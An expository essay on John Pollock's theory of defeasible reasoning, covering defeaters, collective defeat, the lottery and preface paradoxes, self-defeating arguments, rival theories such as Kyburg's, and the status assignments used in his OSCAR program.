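# John L. Pollock on self-defeating arguments, collective defeat and the lottery paradox

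## Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning

John L. Pollock (1940–2009) was an American philosopher at the University of Arizona who tried to state the rules by which a rational thinker adopts and gives up beliefs. He wrote a computer program, OSCAR, to carry out those rules, partly because, as he explained on the project's website, the examples a philosopher can check by thought alone are too simple to test a theory properly.

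Pollock's rules are for defeasible reasoning, in which a thinker may have to withdraw conclusions after learning more or simply thinking further. For example, someone sees that a wall looks grey, concludes that it is grey, and then notices that the light is dim and the wall may well be white. Most reasoning outside mathematics is like this. The word "defeasible" came from the philosophy of law, where H. L. A. Hart applied it in the 1940s to contracts that bind unless some special condition voids them. Roderick Chisholm brought it into epistemology, the theory of knowledge, in 1957. In the early 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers came upon the same subject without knowing the philosophers' work, as Pollock recounts in *Defeasible Reasoning* (2008), a late overview of his theory. They called it nonmonotonic logic.

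Pollock (1994) wrote in *Justification and Defeat* that much of his work on defeat came out of trying to deal with the lottery paradox and the paradox of the preface. In the lottery paradox, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, although one of them has to win. In the paradox of the preface, an author who has checked every claim in a book still has good reason to expect a mistake somewhere in it. Pollock thought the two paradoxes needed opposite answers, although they look alike.

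### Reasons and defeaters

Pollock treated reasoning as building arguments, and reasons as the individual links in those arguments. Every reason has premises and a conclusion. If the premises logically entail the conclusion, the reason is conclusive. A prima facie reason is weaker because its premises only create a presumption in favour of the conclusion, and that presumption holds unless something defeats it.

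Pollock's standing example, which he used again in the 1991 paper *Self-Defeating Arguments*, is colour. If an object looks red, that is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. Suppose a friend who saw the object in daylight reports that it is white. The report is a reason to deny that the object is red, and Pollock called this kind of reason a rebutting defeater. Suppose instead that red lights are shining on the object, which can make things look red when they are not. The lights are no evidence that the object is some other colour, since red things also look red under red light, but it would be a mistake to keep inferring the object's colour from how it looks. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater.

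Pollock defines an undercutting defeater as any reason for denying that the premises of an inference would not be true unless the conclusion were. For example, someone who infers that an object is red because it looks red is assuming that it would not look red unless it were red. Any reason for denying that assumption is an undercutting defeater for the inference.

Rebutting and undercutting also differ in direction. If the friend's report is itself only a prima facie reason for believing that the object is white, then the report and the object's red appearance defeat each other. Undercutting normally runs one way, because an object's looking red is no reason to doubt that someone has switched on a red light. Pollock held that every prima facie reason has non-rebutting defeaters, and that these matter most in any complicated reasoning. The distinction caught on, and Prakken and Horty, in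 *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, credit him with bringing it back into artificial intelligence, where something like it had appeared in work on semantic networks but was dropped because the formal theories were simpler without it.

Both paradoxes rely mainly on one prima facie reason, which Pollock called the statistical syllogism. Let G and F be properties, and let r be a number greater than 0.5. If c is a G, and the probability of a G's being an F is at least r, that is a prima facie reason for believing that c is an F. The reason is stronger when r is higher. For example, if 90 percent of birds can fly, "Tweety is a bird" is a fairly strong reason for believing "Tweety can fly". If only 55 percent of birds could fly, the reason would be weak.

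The statistical syllogism has its own kind of undercutting defeater, the subproperty defeater. It consists of the information that c is also an H and that things that are both G and H are less likely to be F than Gs in general. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, the relevant probability of being able to fly drops from 0.9 to almost zero, and the inference from "bird" to "can fly" is defeated.

The drop in probability can be smaller. Suppose that Tweety grew up in a cage, and that 80 percent of cage-reared birds can fly. Since 0.8 is less than 0.9, the original inference is defeated here too. But "Tweety is a cage-reared bird" is now itself a prima facie reason for the same conclusion, with a strength corresponding to 0.8. So a subproperty defeater requires the reasoner to argue from the most specific information for which a probability is known, but the reasoner can sometimes keep the belief.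 Pollock's whole solution to the paradox of the preface depends on finding a defeater of this kind.

### Arguments, and what it takes to be warranted

In the simplest case, an argument is a list of lines. Each line is either an input, which for humans comes from perception, or a conclusion drawn from earlier lines using some reason. One argument defeats another by supporting a rebutting or undercutting defeater for one of the other's lines. Only lines that rest on prima facie reasons can be defeated this way. A reasoner cannot accept the premises of a deductive step and reject its conclusion, so rejecting the conclusion requires finding fault with an earlier line.

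Pollock added that a reasoner who merely supposes, for the sake of argument, that the lights are red should not lose the right to believe that the object is red. So a defeater that depends on suppositions can defeat only a line that was drawn under at least those same suppositions.

Because deductive steps are immune to defeat, a reasoner with undefeated arguments for each of a hundred claims also has an undefeated argument for their conjunction, the claim that all hundred are true. This is contentious because, if the claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.37. Pollock accepted the arithmetic and concluded that degrees of justification do not behave like probabilities. He imagined a pollster who questions 100 people, is 0.99 sure of having each answer right, and reports that 79 of them preferred one product to another.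 He thought she was surely entitled to this summary, which she would not be if justification shrank the way probability does. I would not put too much weight on the example, because a pollster who has misheard one answer is still very nearly right, and we may be crediting her only with being nearly right.

 The principle matters all the same, since both paradoxes arise by joining many separate beliefs into one.

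What a reasoner ought to believe depends on which arguments are considered, so Pollock distinguished justification from warrant. A belief is justified if it is undefeated given the reasoning done so far. A proposition is warranted if an ideal reasoner, with unlimited time and memory, would eventually believe it and never retract it. A belief can be justified but not warranted, because further reasoning about the same evidence may turn up a defeater that the reasoner had missed.

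No actual reasoner can wait for a guarantee that its beliefs are warranted, and Pollock gave a mathematical reason why. Suppose that a reasoner has a prima facie reason for P. If the denial of P is a theorem of logic, P is not warranted, so a reasoner who insists on a guarantee must first establish that the denial is not a theorem. But Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can establish this in every case where it is true, so the reasoner may wait forever. OSCAR therefore acts on what is justified at the moment and retracts beliefs when necessary. Warrant remains the goal, and Pollock aims to define it in his 1991 theory.

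### The test by levels

Imagine that all the possible arguments are on the table, along with a record of which defeats which. It would be too harsh to throw out every argument that has a defeater, because the defeater may have a defeater of its own. Pollock handled this by running through the arguments again and again, marking each one "in" or "out" on every pass. He called the passes levels, and began with two rules:

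- Every argument is in at level 0.
- An argument is in at level n + 1 if and only if it is in at level 0 and no argument that is in at level n defeats it.

Every argument is in at level 0 under the first rule, so the second rule's condition about level 0 has no effect until Pollock revises the first rule. An argument is ultimately undefeated if there is some level after which it is always in, and a proposition is warranted if at least one ultimately undefeated argument supports it.

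The rules have to correctly handle the case in which a third argument restores the first by defeating the second. Pollock's late overview gives an example. A reasoner has seen many swans, all of them white, and infers that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, which is a rebutting defeater. Then Simon, whom the reasoner regards as very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts the inference that something is true because Herbert says it, but gives no evidence about the colour of swans.

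| Level | Observed swans: all swans are white | Herbert: not all swans are white | Simon: Herbert's word is no guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | in | in |
| 1 | out | out | in |
| 2 | in | out | in |
| 3 and above | in | out | in |

At level 1 only Simon's argument is in, because it is the only one that nothing attacks. At level 2 the argument from observed swans is reinstated, in Pollock's term, because its only defeater, Herbert's argument, was out at level 1. Herbert's argument stays out because Simon's was in. Nothing changes at later levels, so the reasoner is warranted in believing that all swans are white. The belief is false, since Australia has black swans, but warrant is relative to the evidence a reasoner starts from, and this reasoner has not seen any.

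An argument's status can change from level to level before it settles because even levels apply a lenient standard and odd levels a strict one. Level 0 is as lenient as possible. Level 1 is as strict as possible and admits only arguments that have no defeaters. Level 2 is lenient again, though less so than level 0, and admits any argument whose defeaters all have defeaters themselves. The later levels continue to alternate, and an ultimately undefeated argument is one that meets both standards. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proved that, when no argument defeats itself, this test picks out the same arguments as the grounded semantics, a cautious standard in his general theory of argument. This result is some evidence that the levels are more than a bookkeeping device. Prakken and Horty describe the proof.

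The Tweety example, which Prakken and Horty also work through, is slightly harder. One argument runs from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety can fly". A second, which runs from "Tweety is a penguin, and most penguins cannot fly" to "Tweety cannot fly", rebuts the first and is rebutted by it. A third argument supplies the subproperty defeater, that penguins are a kind of bird for which the general figure is unreliable, and it undercuts the first. At level 1 only the third argument is in. At level 2 the second is in as well, because its only defeater, the first, was out at level 1. The first never returns, so the warranted conclusion is that Tweety cannot fly. Without the third argument, the first two would alternate together between in and out from level to level and never settle, which is the smallest case of collective defeat.

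In the 1991 paper, Pollock bases this theory on the simplifying assumption that all reasons are equally strong. He knew this was false, and his own statistical syllogism contradicts it. If Jones is much more reliable than Smith, and Jones says that it is raining while Smith says that it is not, it is sensible to believe Jones, but on the simplified theory the two reports cancel out. The level test can therefore be trusted only where the competing reasons are about equally good. Pollock had dealt with differing strengths in a separate paper and expected the two treatments to fit together, but he never reached an account that satisfied him for long. In his 2008 overview, he rejected his 1995 proposal and said only that its 2002 successor, or some minor variation of it, might be correct.

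The other weakness is the rule that every argument is in at level 0. Some arguments are self-defeating because they contain a defeater for one of their own steps. Pollock had noticed them by 1987, and according to Prakken and Horty, his test of that year already excluded them at level 0. At the time he considered them an isolated phenomenon "of little more than technical interest". By 1991 he thought they were everywhere, and that a theory without an adequate way of handling them would let them defeat almost every conclusion reached by defeasible reasoning.

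## Collective defeat and the lottery paradox

Collective defeat occurs when arguments defeat one another and nothing outside the group resolves the conflict. Pollock's 1991 definition covers any set of arguments in which every member has a defeater inside the set and no member has one outside it. No argument in such a set is ultimately undefeated. The 1994 definition is slightly broader because it allows a defeater from outside the set if that defeater is itself defeated.

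Two arguments are enough for collective defeat, as in the Tweety example without its third argument. Suppose Smith and Jones are equally reliable. Smith says it is raining outside, and Jones says it is a fine sunny day. The arguments from their reports are both in at level 0, out at level 1 because each defeats the other, and in again at level 2 because neither was in at level 1 to defeat the other. They continue to alternate, in at even levels and out at odd ones, so the reasoner is not warranted in believing either report. Larger sets behave the same way.

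Pollock calls an argument provisionally defeated if it never settles as in or out. An argument is defeated outright if it is out at every level after some point, as Herbert's was in the swan example. A reasoner should not accept the conclusion in either case, but a provisionally defeated argument can still block other arguments. Suppose an outdoor thermometer reads 12 degrees, but it reads too low when wet. Rain would undercut the inference from the reading to the temperature. Smith's argument for rain is in at even levels, so the thermometer argument is out at odd ones, and the reasoner should withhold belief about the temperature too. If it turned out that Smith was joking, Smith's argument would be defeated outright and the reasoner could trust the thermometer again.

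Without this category, a reasoner's conclusions would depend on the order in which they considered the arguments. Suppose argument B conflicts with both A and C, and a tie between two arguments strips both of all their force. A reasoner who considered B and C first would then keep A, while one who considered A and B first would keep C.

### Withholding belief or picking a side

Researchers in artificial intelligence distinguish skeptical reasoners, who withhold belief when the reasons on each side are equally good, from credulous reasoners, who pick a conclusion at random. Some researchers regarded the choice between the two as a matter of taste. Pollock thought credulous reasoners "are just wrong". If someone admits to having no better reason to expect rain than sunshine, and then announces a decision to believe it will rain, they are not being rational.

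Jon Doyle and Richmond Thomason had defended credulous reasoning to Pollock on practical grounds, arguing that an agent that has to act is often better off doing something than nothing. Doyle gave the example of choosing between two picnic sites that look equally good, where it is sensible to pick one at random. Pollock replied with a medical diagnosis in which the evidence supports two diseases equally. Neither disease is serious if left untreated, but treatment for the wrong one would make the patient much worse, so the best thing to do is wait.

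Either picnic site is better than no picnic, while either treatment is worse than no treatment. An agent that broke every tie by adopting a belief at random could not tell these situations apart, because in both it would hold a belief with no record that it was a guess. Pollock therefore wanted an agent to record the tie when reasoning about what to believe, and to take it into account when deciding what to do. This seems right for ties, but nobody would ordinarily say that the evidence about a lottery ticket is tied, and Pollock's theory has to explain why it is.

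### A million tickets

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. In Pollock's version, a fair lottery has one million tickets, and exactly one will win. Your ticket has a 0.000001 probability of winning, so the statistical syllogism gives you a very strong prima facie reason to believe that it will lose. You have the same reason to believe this of every other ticket, but these beliefs cannot all be true, because one ticket will win. Raising the probability required for belief does not help, because the same problem arises in a large enough lottery.

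Pollock (1986), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, derives the tie from the way arguments combine. In a lottery with three tickets, one of which has to win, ticket 3 wins if tickets 1 and 2 lose. So the reasons for believing that tickets 1 and 2 will lose combine into a reason for denying that ticket 3 will lose. The same goes for the other two tickets.

In general, let R be something the reasoner is already warranted in believing, such as the description of the lottery. (How anyone can be warranted in believing the description is a separate problem.) Let P₁, …, Pₙ be claims that cannot all be true if R is true, and suppose the reasoner has equally good prima facie reasons for each. For any Pᵢ, R and the other claims together entail that Pᵢ is false. Pollock held that an argument is as good as its weakest link, so this argument against Pᵢ is as good as the argument for it. If nothing else defeats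 any of the reasons, they all defeat one another.

The set also has to be minimal, meaning that dropping any one claim makes the rest consistent with R. Suppose someone adds "grass is green" to the predictions about tickets. The enlarged set is still inconsistent with R, and since a contradiction entails everything, the predictions and R together entail that grass is not green. That is no reason to doubt that grass is green. The minimality requirement excludes the enlarged set because the predictions contradict R even without the claim about grass.

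Pollock concludes that you may not believe of any ticket, including your own, that it will lose. You may still believe that each ticket is very unlikely to win, since a million such beliefs are consistent with one another.

The verdict depends heavily on the weakest-link principle. The argument that your ticket will win relies on 999,999 predictions that other tickets will lose, and the probability that all of them are true is one in a million. Pollock counts this argument as equal in strength to the argument that your ticket will lose, whose conclusion has a probability of 0.999999. Anyone who thinks that risk accumulates with each added premise will deny that the two arguments tie.

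### The billion-dollar ticket

Pollock also gave an argument for his verdict that does not depend on how arguments combine. Suppose that a ticket costs one dollar, has one chance in a million of winning, and pays a billion dollars if it wins. It is worth a thousand dollars on average, so you should obviously buy it. But if you were justified in believing that the ticket will lose, and not just that it will probably lose, you should refuse it whatever the prize. So you are not justified in believing that it will lose.

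Kyburg's account of belief avoids this conclusion. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (Kyburg 2013, first published in 1997) defines accepting a claim as treating it as true within some range of circumstances. If the ratio of costs to benefits in your decisions always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a probability of 0.75 might as well be certainty, because you will never meet odds that make it worth betting the other way. Similarly, a probability of 0.999999 is as good as certainty for stakes of up to about a million to one. Pollock's ticket offers a billion to one, which is outside that range. You can therefore accept that your ticket will lose when you plan next year's budget, but stop treating that as settled when someone offers you the ticket at those odds.

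Pollock's argument would also rule out beliefs that his theory is supposed to allow. Suppose the wall in front of you looks red, and someone offers to sell you, for a dollar, a certificate that pays a billion dollars if it is not red. There is some small chance that hidden red lights are shining on a white wall, and even a tiny chance would make the certificate a bargain. By Pollock's reasoning, you would then not be justified in believing that the wall is red. He could reply that the offer is suspicious, and Kyburg agrees that a shifty stranger who offers two to one that Tweety cannot fly gives you evidence that something is going on. But the same difficulty arises if the seller is trustworthy. The billion-dollar ticket shows that people should not act on a belief regardless of the stakes, which is true of nearly all beliefs, not only those about lotteries.

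### Giving up conjunction

Kyburg's solution to the paradox is to accept of each ticket that it will lose, but to reject the conjunction that they will all lose. The accepted beliefs cannot all be true, but Kyburg thinks this kind of inconsistency is fairly harmless. A reasoner never accepts a statement of the form "S and not S", since no such statement is probable. Similarly, scientists can be sure of each measurement that it is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally sure that at least one in a thousand or so is not.

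Kyburg also worked out how far a reasoner can still conjoin accepted claims. If each of k claims has a probability of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε, whether or not the claims are independent. So a reasoner who accepts claims at a threshold of 0.99 can accept the conjunction of any two at 0.98, and of any ten at 0.90. It takes at least a hundred such claims to derive a contradiction. In the million-ticket lottery, a reasoner could accept at a threshold of 0.999 that none of a given thousand tickets will win.

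Pollock rejected Kyburg's view. In *Epistemology and Probability* (1983), he cited it as an example of the "epistemological absurdity" into which probability theorists had been lured, and in 1986 he added that it left deduction with no significant role in acquiring warranted beliefs. The later objection is overstated, because on Kyburg's view deduction from a single accepted claim is completely safe and deduction from a few claims is nearly so. Kyburg gives up only the guarantee that a long argument is as good as its weakest step. Pollock defends that guarantee on the ground that deductive steps are immune to defeat, but his defence assumes that an argument can fail only at some particular step. Kyburg's point is that many small risks can add up to a large one without any single step being at fault.

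Most philosophers have nevertheless agreed with Pollock on conjunction. One exception is David Makinson, who devised the paradox of the preface. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he treats conjunction as a "lossy" rule and argues that inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

### Believing that most of the tickets will lose

One can keep conjunction and still believe that some tickets will lose. Gilbert Harman suggested in 1986 that someone who infers that ticket 1 will lose must then recalculate the odds that ticket 2 will lose, which are now slightly lower, and do the same for each ticket after that. The inferences have to stop when the odds are no longer good enough. The philosopher Igor Douven used this idea in 2008 to challenge everyone who, like Pollock, forbids believing of any ticket that it will lose.

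Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.999. In a million-ticket lottery, a reasoner who follows Harman can come to believe of 999,000 tickets that they will lose. The chance that all these beliefs are true is only one in a thousand, since the winner would have to be among the other thousand tickets. But at most one of the beliefs can be false, so the reasoner is certain to gain at least 998,999 true beliefs. If the aim of belief is to have many true beliefs and few false ones, this result serves that aim very well. Douven pointed out that any theory that forbids believing that lottery tickets will lose could get the same benefit by adding a clause that permits such beliefs for all but one ticket.

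Douven acknowledged that the reasoner would have to choose the tickets at random. He saw no proof that this drawback outweighs the gain in true beliefs, but Pollock's point about the diagnosis applies. Someone who really believed that 999,000 particular tickets will lose would think that each of the remaining thousand had one chance in a thousand. If the prize were a billion dollars, they would value each of those tickets at a million dollars when it is worth a thousand. They could avoid the mistake by remembering that they had picked the tickets at random, but then the beliefs would not affect their decision.

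Douven never liked his conclusion and presented it as a puzzle. He later proposed that people should avoid beliefs that would mislead their future selves. Someone who recalls the belief that ticket 4711 will lose, but not where it came from, may well suppose that it was based on inside information. On this view, beliefs about lottery tickets are unacceptable even when they are true.

### Turning any likely claim into a lottery

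Korb (1992), in *The Collapse of Collective Defeat*, objected to Pollock that collective defeat may rule out far more than beliefs about lottery tickets. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (Doerpmund 2013, first published in 1997) quotes Korb's claim that "one can 'lotterize' just about any inductive inference problem".

Suppose that a parcel has a 0.99 probability of arriving tomorrow, and let P be the claim that it will arrive. Divide the day into 99 time slots so that the parcel is equally likely to arrive in each. Each slot then has a probability of 0.01, as does non-arrival, so the case is equivalent to a lottery with a hundred tickets. Each of the 99 claims of the form "the parcel will not arrive in this slot" has a probability of 0.99, as does P. These hundred claims cannot all be true. By the principle of collective defeat, none of them is warranted, so you are not entitled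 to believe that the parcel will arrive.

Doerpmund replies that the set is not minimal. If P is warranted, he argues, the reasoner can take it as given, and the 99 claims about slots are already inconsistent with it. Those claims then defeat one another but not P, so the reasoner believes that the parcel will arrive but has no belief about when.

But this only works if P is already warranted. Suppose that the only support for P is its probability, which is the case Korb is interested in. The 99 claims about slots are then consistent, since they would all be true if the parcel got lost. They contradict each other only when P is added. Every other claim is needed for the contradiction too. Without the one about slot 7, for example, the rest would all be true if the parcel arrived in slot 7. So the hundred claims are a minimal inconsistent set after all. Doerpmund concedes that Korb's argument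 is correct if P is not warranted, but calls it irrelevant in that case, because no further argument against P is needed. This objection is mistaken, because whether P is warranted is the question at issue, and Korb's argument gives a reason to answer no.

The problem also arises without artificial time slots. Doerpmund describes an example by the computer scientist David Poole, in which all we know about Tweety is that Tweety is a bird. Tweety is unlikely to be a sandpiper, unlikely to be a canary, and so on through every kind of bird that flies. Together, these conclusions entail that Tweety cannot fly. Doerpmund suggests that Pollock's theory leaves us undecided about Tweety's species but still lets us conclude that Tweety can fly. It is unclear why it would, since the argument that Tweety cannot fly is only provisionally defeated and can therefore still block the argument that Tweety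 can.

Pollock had found a version of this problem himself nine years before Korb. He started from a horse race devised by Keith Lehrer, with 25 equally likely finishing orders, 24 of which have horse 1 winning. It seems reasonable to believe that horse 1 will win. But every set of 24 orders is equally probable, and the result cannot fall in all of them. Pollock then generalised the example with coin tosses. Seven tosses are enough for a claim P with a probability of 0.99. They have 128 possible sequences, and for each one the reasoner can form the claim "either P is false or this sequence will not come up". Each of these claims is at least as probable as P. One of the sequences has to come up, so together the claims entail that P is false.

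Pollock concluded that high probability alone cannot be a prima facie reason for belief. His 1986 statement of the statistical syllogism therefore also requires the property F to be projectible with respect to G. The term "projectible" comes from Nelson Goodman's work on induction. Roughly, a property is projectible if finding it in a sample is a reason to expect it in new cases. Pollock held that "either A or B" is not generally projectible even when A and B are. This would block the coin-toss argument, since all its claims have the form "either P is false or …".

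The condition less clearly blocks the parcel argument. If we treat the time slots like tickets, "not being the slot in which the parcel arrives" is a single property that each slot has with a probability of 0.99, and it looks just as projectible as "not being the ticket that wins". If Pollock excludes the property of slots, he seems to have no grounds for keeping the property of tickets. But if he excludes both, there is no prima facie reason to believe that any given ticket will lose, and collective defeat is not needed to solve the lottery paradox.

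In *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Williamson (2006) complain that Pollock never properly defined projectibility. They also prove that no purely formal condition, stated in terms of logic and probability alone, could serve its purpose. The parcel example illustrates the proof. The hundred outcomes are treated as equally likely, and P is false only in the one where the parcel gets lost. Swapping that outcome with slot 7 turns P into the claim that the parcel will not arrive in slot 7, which has the same formal features as P. Any formal rule that accepts P must therefore accept this claim too, and likewise for every other slot. The rule then accepts a hundred claims, each ruling out a different outcome, and their conjunction is a contradiction.

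The theorem shows that, given a finite number of equally likely possibilities, a formal rule that allows conjunction must either accept a contradiction or accept nothing with a probability below 1. This is awkward for Pollock, who held that a correct theory of rationality must be able to run on a computer. He would therefore need a definition of projectibility precise enough to program. Kyburg avoids the problem because the proof needs unrestricted conjunction, which he rejects.

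## Arguments that defeat themselves

Pollock kept the rule that lets a reasoner join separate conclusions into one, and he let tied arguments still block other arguments. Each choice is defensible, but together they create a serious problem, because a reasoner who joins two conflicting conclusions can deduce anything from them.

### How one disagreement could block every belief

Pollock's 1991 paper illustrates the problem with a reasoner who knows P, Q and S. Each of the three gives the reasoner a prima facie reason to believe something else: P supports R, Q supports not-R, and S supports an unrelated claim, T. Since P and Q are equally good reasons, the reasoner should believe neither R nor not-R, but should still believe T.

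For example, suppose Smith says that it is raining, Jones says that it is not, and the reasoner has read on the museum's website that the museum is open. Smith's report entails that either it is raining or the museum is closed. Jones's report entails that it is not raining, so the museum is closed. Every step after the two reports is deductively valid, and the conclusion rebuts the argument from the website.

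At level 0 all four arguments are in. At level 1 they are all out, because the two weather arguments defeat each other, each of them defeats the joined argument, and the joined argument defeats the one from the website. All four continue to alternate between in and out, as tied arguments do, so the argument from the website is provisionally defeated. It cannot defeat the joined argument, which reaches its conclusion by deduction, because deductive steps cannot be defeated.

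The same problem would arise for any other defeasible belief in place of the one about the museum. Unless Pollock changed the theory, a single tie anywhere in a person's reasoning would leave that person with no warranted defeasible beliefs.

Pollock considered the joined argument "internally defective" because it uses two conclusions that defeat each other. He called such an argument directly self-defeated and revised the first rule of the level test so that an argument is in at level 0 only if it does not defeat itself. Later levels admit only arguments that were in at level 0, so the joined argument is never in. The argument from the website is then in at every level, while the weather reports still tie.

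### Believing the description of the lottery

In the lottery paradox, the reasoner is assumed to know how the lottery works. In practice, people read this in a newspaper or hear it from someone, so they have only a prima facie reason to believe it. Suppose a newspaper describes the million-ticket lottery, and the reasoner infers from the description that each ticket will lose. Together these predictions entail that no ticket will win, and therefore that the description is false.

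If this argument merely tied with the argument from the newspaper, nobody could be warranted in believing the description of a lottery. Pollock later called this "the lottery paradox paradox". His 1991 solution is that the argument against the description depends on the description, because without it there would be no reason to expect any ticket to lose. The argument therefore defeats one of its own steps, and the revised rule excludes it.

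The predictions about individual tickets remain defeated even if this argument is excluded. The argument that ticket 3 will win defeats only the prediction that ticket 3 will lose. That prediction is not one of the argument's own steps, so the argument does not directly defeat itself.

### The pink elephant

Excluding a self-defeating argument can leave a reasoner with beliefs that do not fit together. In Pollock's example, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink. People generally tell the truth, so the reasoner infers that the elephant looks pink, and from this that it is pink. But the reasoner also has good evidence that Robert becomes unreliable around pink elephants. Together with the conclusion that the elephant is pink, this evidence is a reason not to rely on Robert's word that it looks pink.

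This final conclusion undercuts an inference that it depends on, so its argument is out at level 0. Nothing else attacks the earlier steps. The reasoner would therefore be warranted in believing that the elephant is pink, and in believing that Robert is unreliable around pink elephants, but not in believing both together. That cannot be right, because the last step only joined the two claims, and if their conjunction is unacceptable, at least one of them must be too.

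Pollock thought the reasoner should clearly keep the evidence about Robert and stop believing that the elephant looks pink. But Robert's unreliability around pink elephants is not, by itself, a reason to doubt his report about this elephant. It is neither a rebutting nor an undercutting defeater, so Pollock added a third way for arguments to defeat one another, which he called indirect defeat.

When an argument ends by defeating one of its own earlier steps, we can trace its conclusion back through any deductive steps to the nearest defeasible ones. The arguments for those that don't depend on the step under attack jointly defeat that step. In the elephant case, the only one left is the claim that Robert is unreliable around pink elephants. This claim defeats the inference that the elephant looks pink, so the belief that the elephant is pink is defeated too.

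In the newspaper case, the argument against the description of the lottery rests on predictions that individual tickets will lose, and each prediction depends on that description. Under Pollock's rule, these predictions are self-defeating too, so they are excluded at every level. The reasoner is still not justified in believing of any given ticket that it will lose, but for a different reason. The predictions defeat one another when the description is simply given, but are excluded from the start when it comes from a newspaper. It seems odd that reading about the lottery in a newspaper should make this difference.

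Pollock soon had to add clauses to his definitions. If Smith says "it is raining and cold", a reasoner can deduce that the museum is closed without writing "it is raining" on a separate line. The argument is just as bad, although no line directly contradicts another. Pollock therefore also had to count indirect defeat when testing for self-defeat.

Pollock found further support for this approach. Suppose someone sees many birds fly, infers that most birds can fly and therefore that Tweety can, and then learns that Tweety has a broken wing. The sensible response is to give up the belief about Tweety and keep the generalisation about birds. Under what Pollock called the priority principle, defeat passes back through deductive steps but stops at the last defeasible one. Conditional reasoning could be used to violate this principle, by arguing that if most birds can fly, then Tweety can fly,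 and that since Tweety cannot fly, it is false that most birds can. But this argument relies on the evidence of the broken wing, which also defeats its step from "most birds can fly" to "Tweety can fly". The argument is therefore self-defeating, and Pollock saw no other way to block it.

### Why Pollock gave up these rules

In 1994, Pollock abandoned this approach because the restrictions it required became "increasingly ad hoc" as the examples grew more complicated. Prakken and Horty give an example of a deeper problem. A witness named John says that he is not credible and that the suspect hit the victim. The argument that John is not credible relies on John's word, so it defeats itself. If self-defeating arguments are out at every level, this one cannot defeat anything else, and the reasoner ends up believing John about the suspect.

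Prakken and Horty use this case against Pollock's 1987 theory, but the 1991 rules give the same result because they also exclude the argument that John is not credible. A good theory has to distinguish between self-defeating arguments. The argument that the museum is closed should not block anything, but John's admission should stop people from relying on his other testimony.

Pollock looked for help in two rival theories from artificial intelligence. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, uses rules of the form "given A, conclude B unless there is an exception", and collects their conclusions into consistent sets called extensions. The skeptical version, which Pollock considered, allows only conclusions that are in every extension. John McCarthy's circumscription, also from 1980, assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal and allows only conclusions that are true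 in every case that fits this assumption.

Both theories allow the reasoner to believe that the museum is open. In default logic, for example, one extension contains "it is raining" and another contains "it is not raining", but none contains both, so the conclusion that the museum is closed never appears. Each theory fails on another case:

- **Circumscription** goes wrong on the newspaper's description of the lottery. It implies that at least one inference involves an abnormality, but this could be the inference from the newspaper, so the reasoner cannot accept the description. Default logic handles this case correctly.
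- **Default logic** goes wrong on arguments structured like the pink elephant case. They have no extensions, so either nothing is justified, including the premises, or everything is. Circumscription correctly withholds the belief that the elephant looks pink.

In his 2008 overview, Pollock conceded that some versions of circumscription might handle the lottery paradox correctly by ranking abnormalities, but he considered the rankings ad hoc.

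Pollock learned from these theories to keep track of which conclusions can be acceptable together. His levels had put all tied conclusions into what he called an "unstructured pot", which lost the information that "it is raining" and "it is not raining" cannot both be acceptable.

### Status assignments

Pollock's 1994 theory represents the reasoner's steps as nodes in an inference graph, with links showing which steps support or defeat others. A status assignment marks nodes "defeated" or "undefeated" according to three rules. Koons (2025), in *John Pollock's System*, gives the same definition:

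1. A node is undefeated if nothing defeats it or any of the steps it depends on.
2. A node is undefeated if and only if all its immediate premises are undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated.
3. A node is defeated if and only if at least one of its immediate premises is defeated or at least one of its defeaters is undefeated.

More than one assignment may satisfy these rules. The reasoner should believe a conclusion if its node is undefeated on every assignment. If the node is undefeated on some assignments but not others, it is provisionally defeated. If it is undefeated on none, Pollock calls it defeated outright.

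The weather reports allow two assignments. In one, "it is raining" is undefeated and "it is not raining" is defeated, and in the other the reverse holds. The argument that the museum is closed depends on both claims, so it is defeated in both assignments. "The museum is open" is therefore undefeated in both, and the reasoner should believe it. Pollock no longer needs a special rule against self-defeating arguments to get this result.

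OSCAR finds the assignments without checking every possible marking, which would be impractical. Each node can be defeated, undefeated or unmarked, so 20 nodes allow almost 3.5 billion combinations. OSCAR first marks the nodes that face no threat of defeat and works out the consequences. If it gets stuck, it takes an unmarked node whose premises are all undefeated and tries both markings. In the weather case, either marking of "it is raining" determines all the other markings. When a trial marking leads to a contradiction, OSCAR keeps as much of the assignment as is consistent. It also discards any assignment that is part of a larger one.

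A lottery with three tickets has three assignments, even if the description comes from a newspaper:

| Assignment | Description is true | Ticket 1 loses | Ticket 2 loses | Ticket 3 loses | Description is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | undefeated | defeated | undefeated | undefeated | defeated |
| B | undefeated | undefeated | defeated | undefeated | defeated |
| C | undefeated | undefeated | undefeated | defeated | defeated |
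| Result | undefeated | provisionally defeated | provisionally defeated | provisionally defeated | defeated outright |

On each assignment, two undefeated predictions defeat the third. The argument against the description needs all three predictions, so it fails on every assignment. Each prediction is defeated on one assignment, so the reasoner can believe the description but none of the predictions. Pollock's version has a million tickets and therefore a million assignments, with a different prediction defeated on each.

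The pink elephant case has no complete assignment. If "the elephant looks pink" is undefeated, then so are "the elephant is pink" and its conjunction with the claim about Robert's unreliability. But that conjunction defeats "the elephant looks pink". If "the elephant looks pink" is defeated instead, the conjunction is defeated too, so nothing defeats "the elephant looks pink". Pollock therefore allowed an assignment to leave nodes unmarked, as long as it is not part of a larger consistent one. The only such assignment here marks the claim about Robert as undefeated and leaves the other three conclusions unmarked, so the reasoner believes that claim and none of the others.

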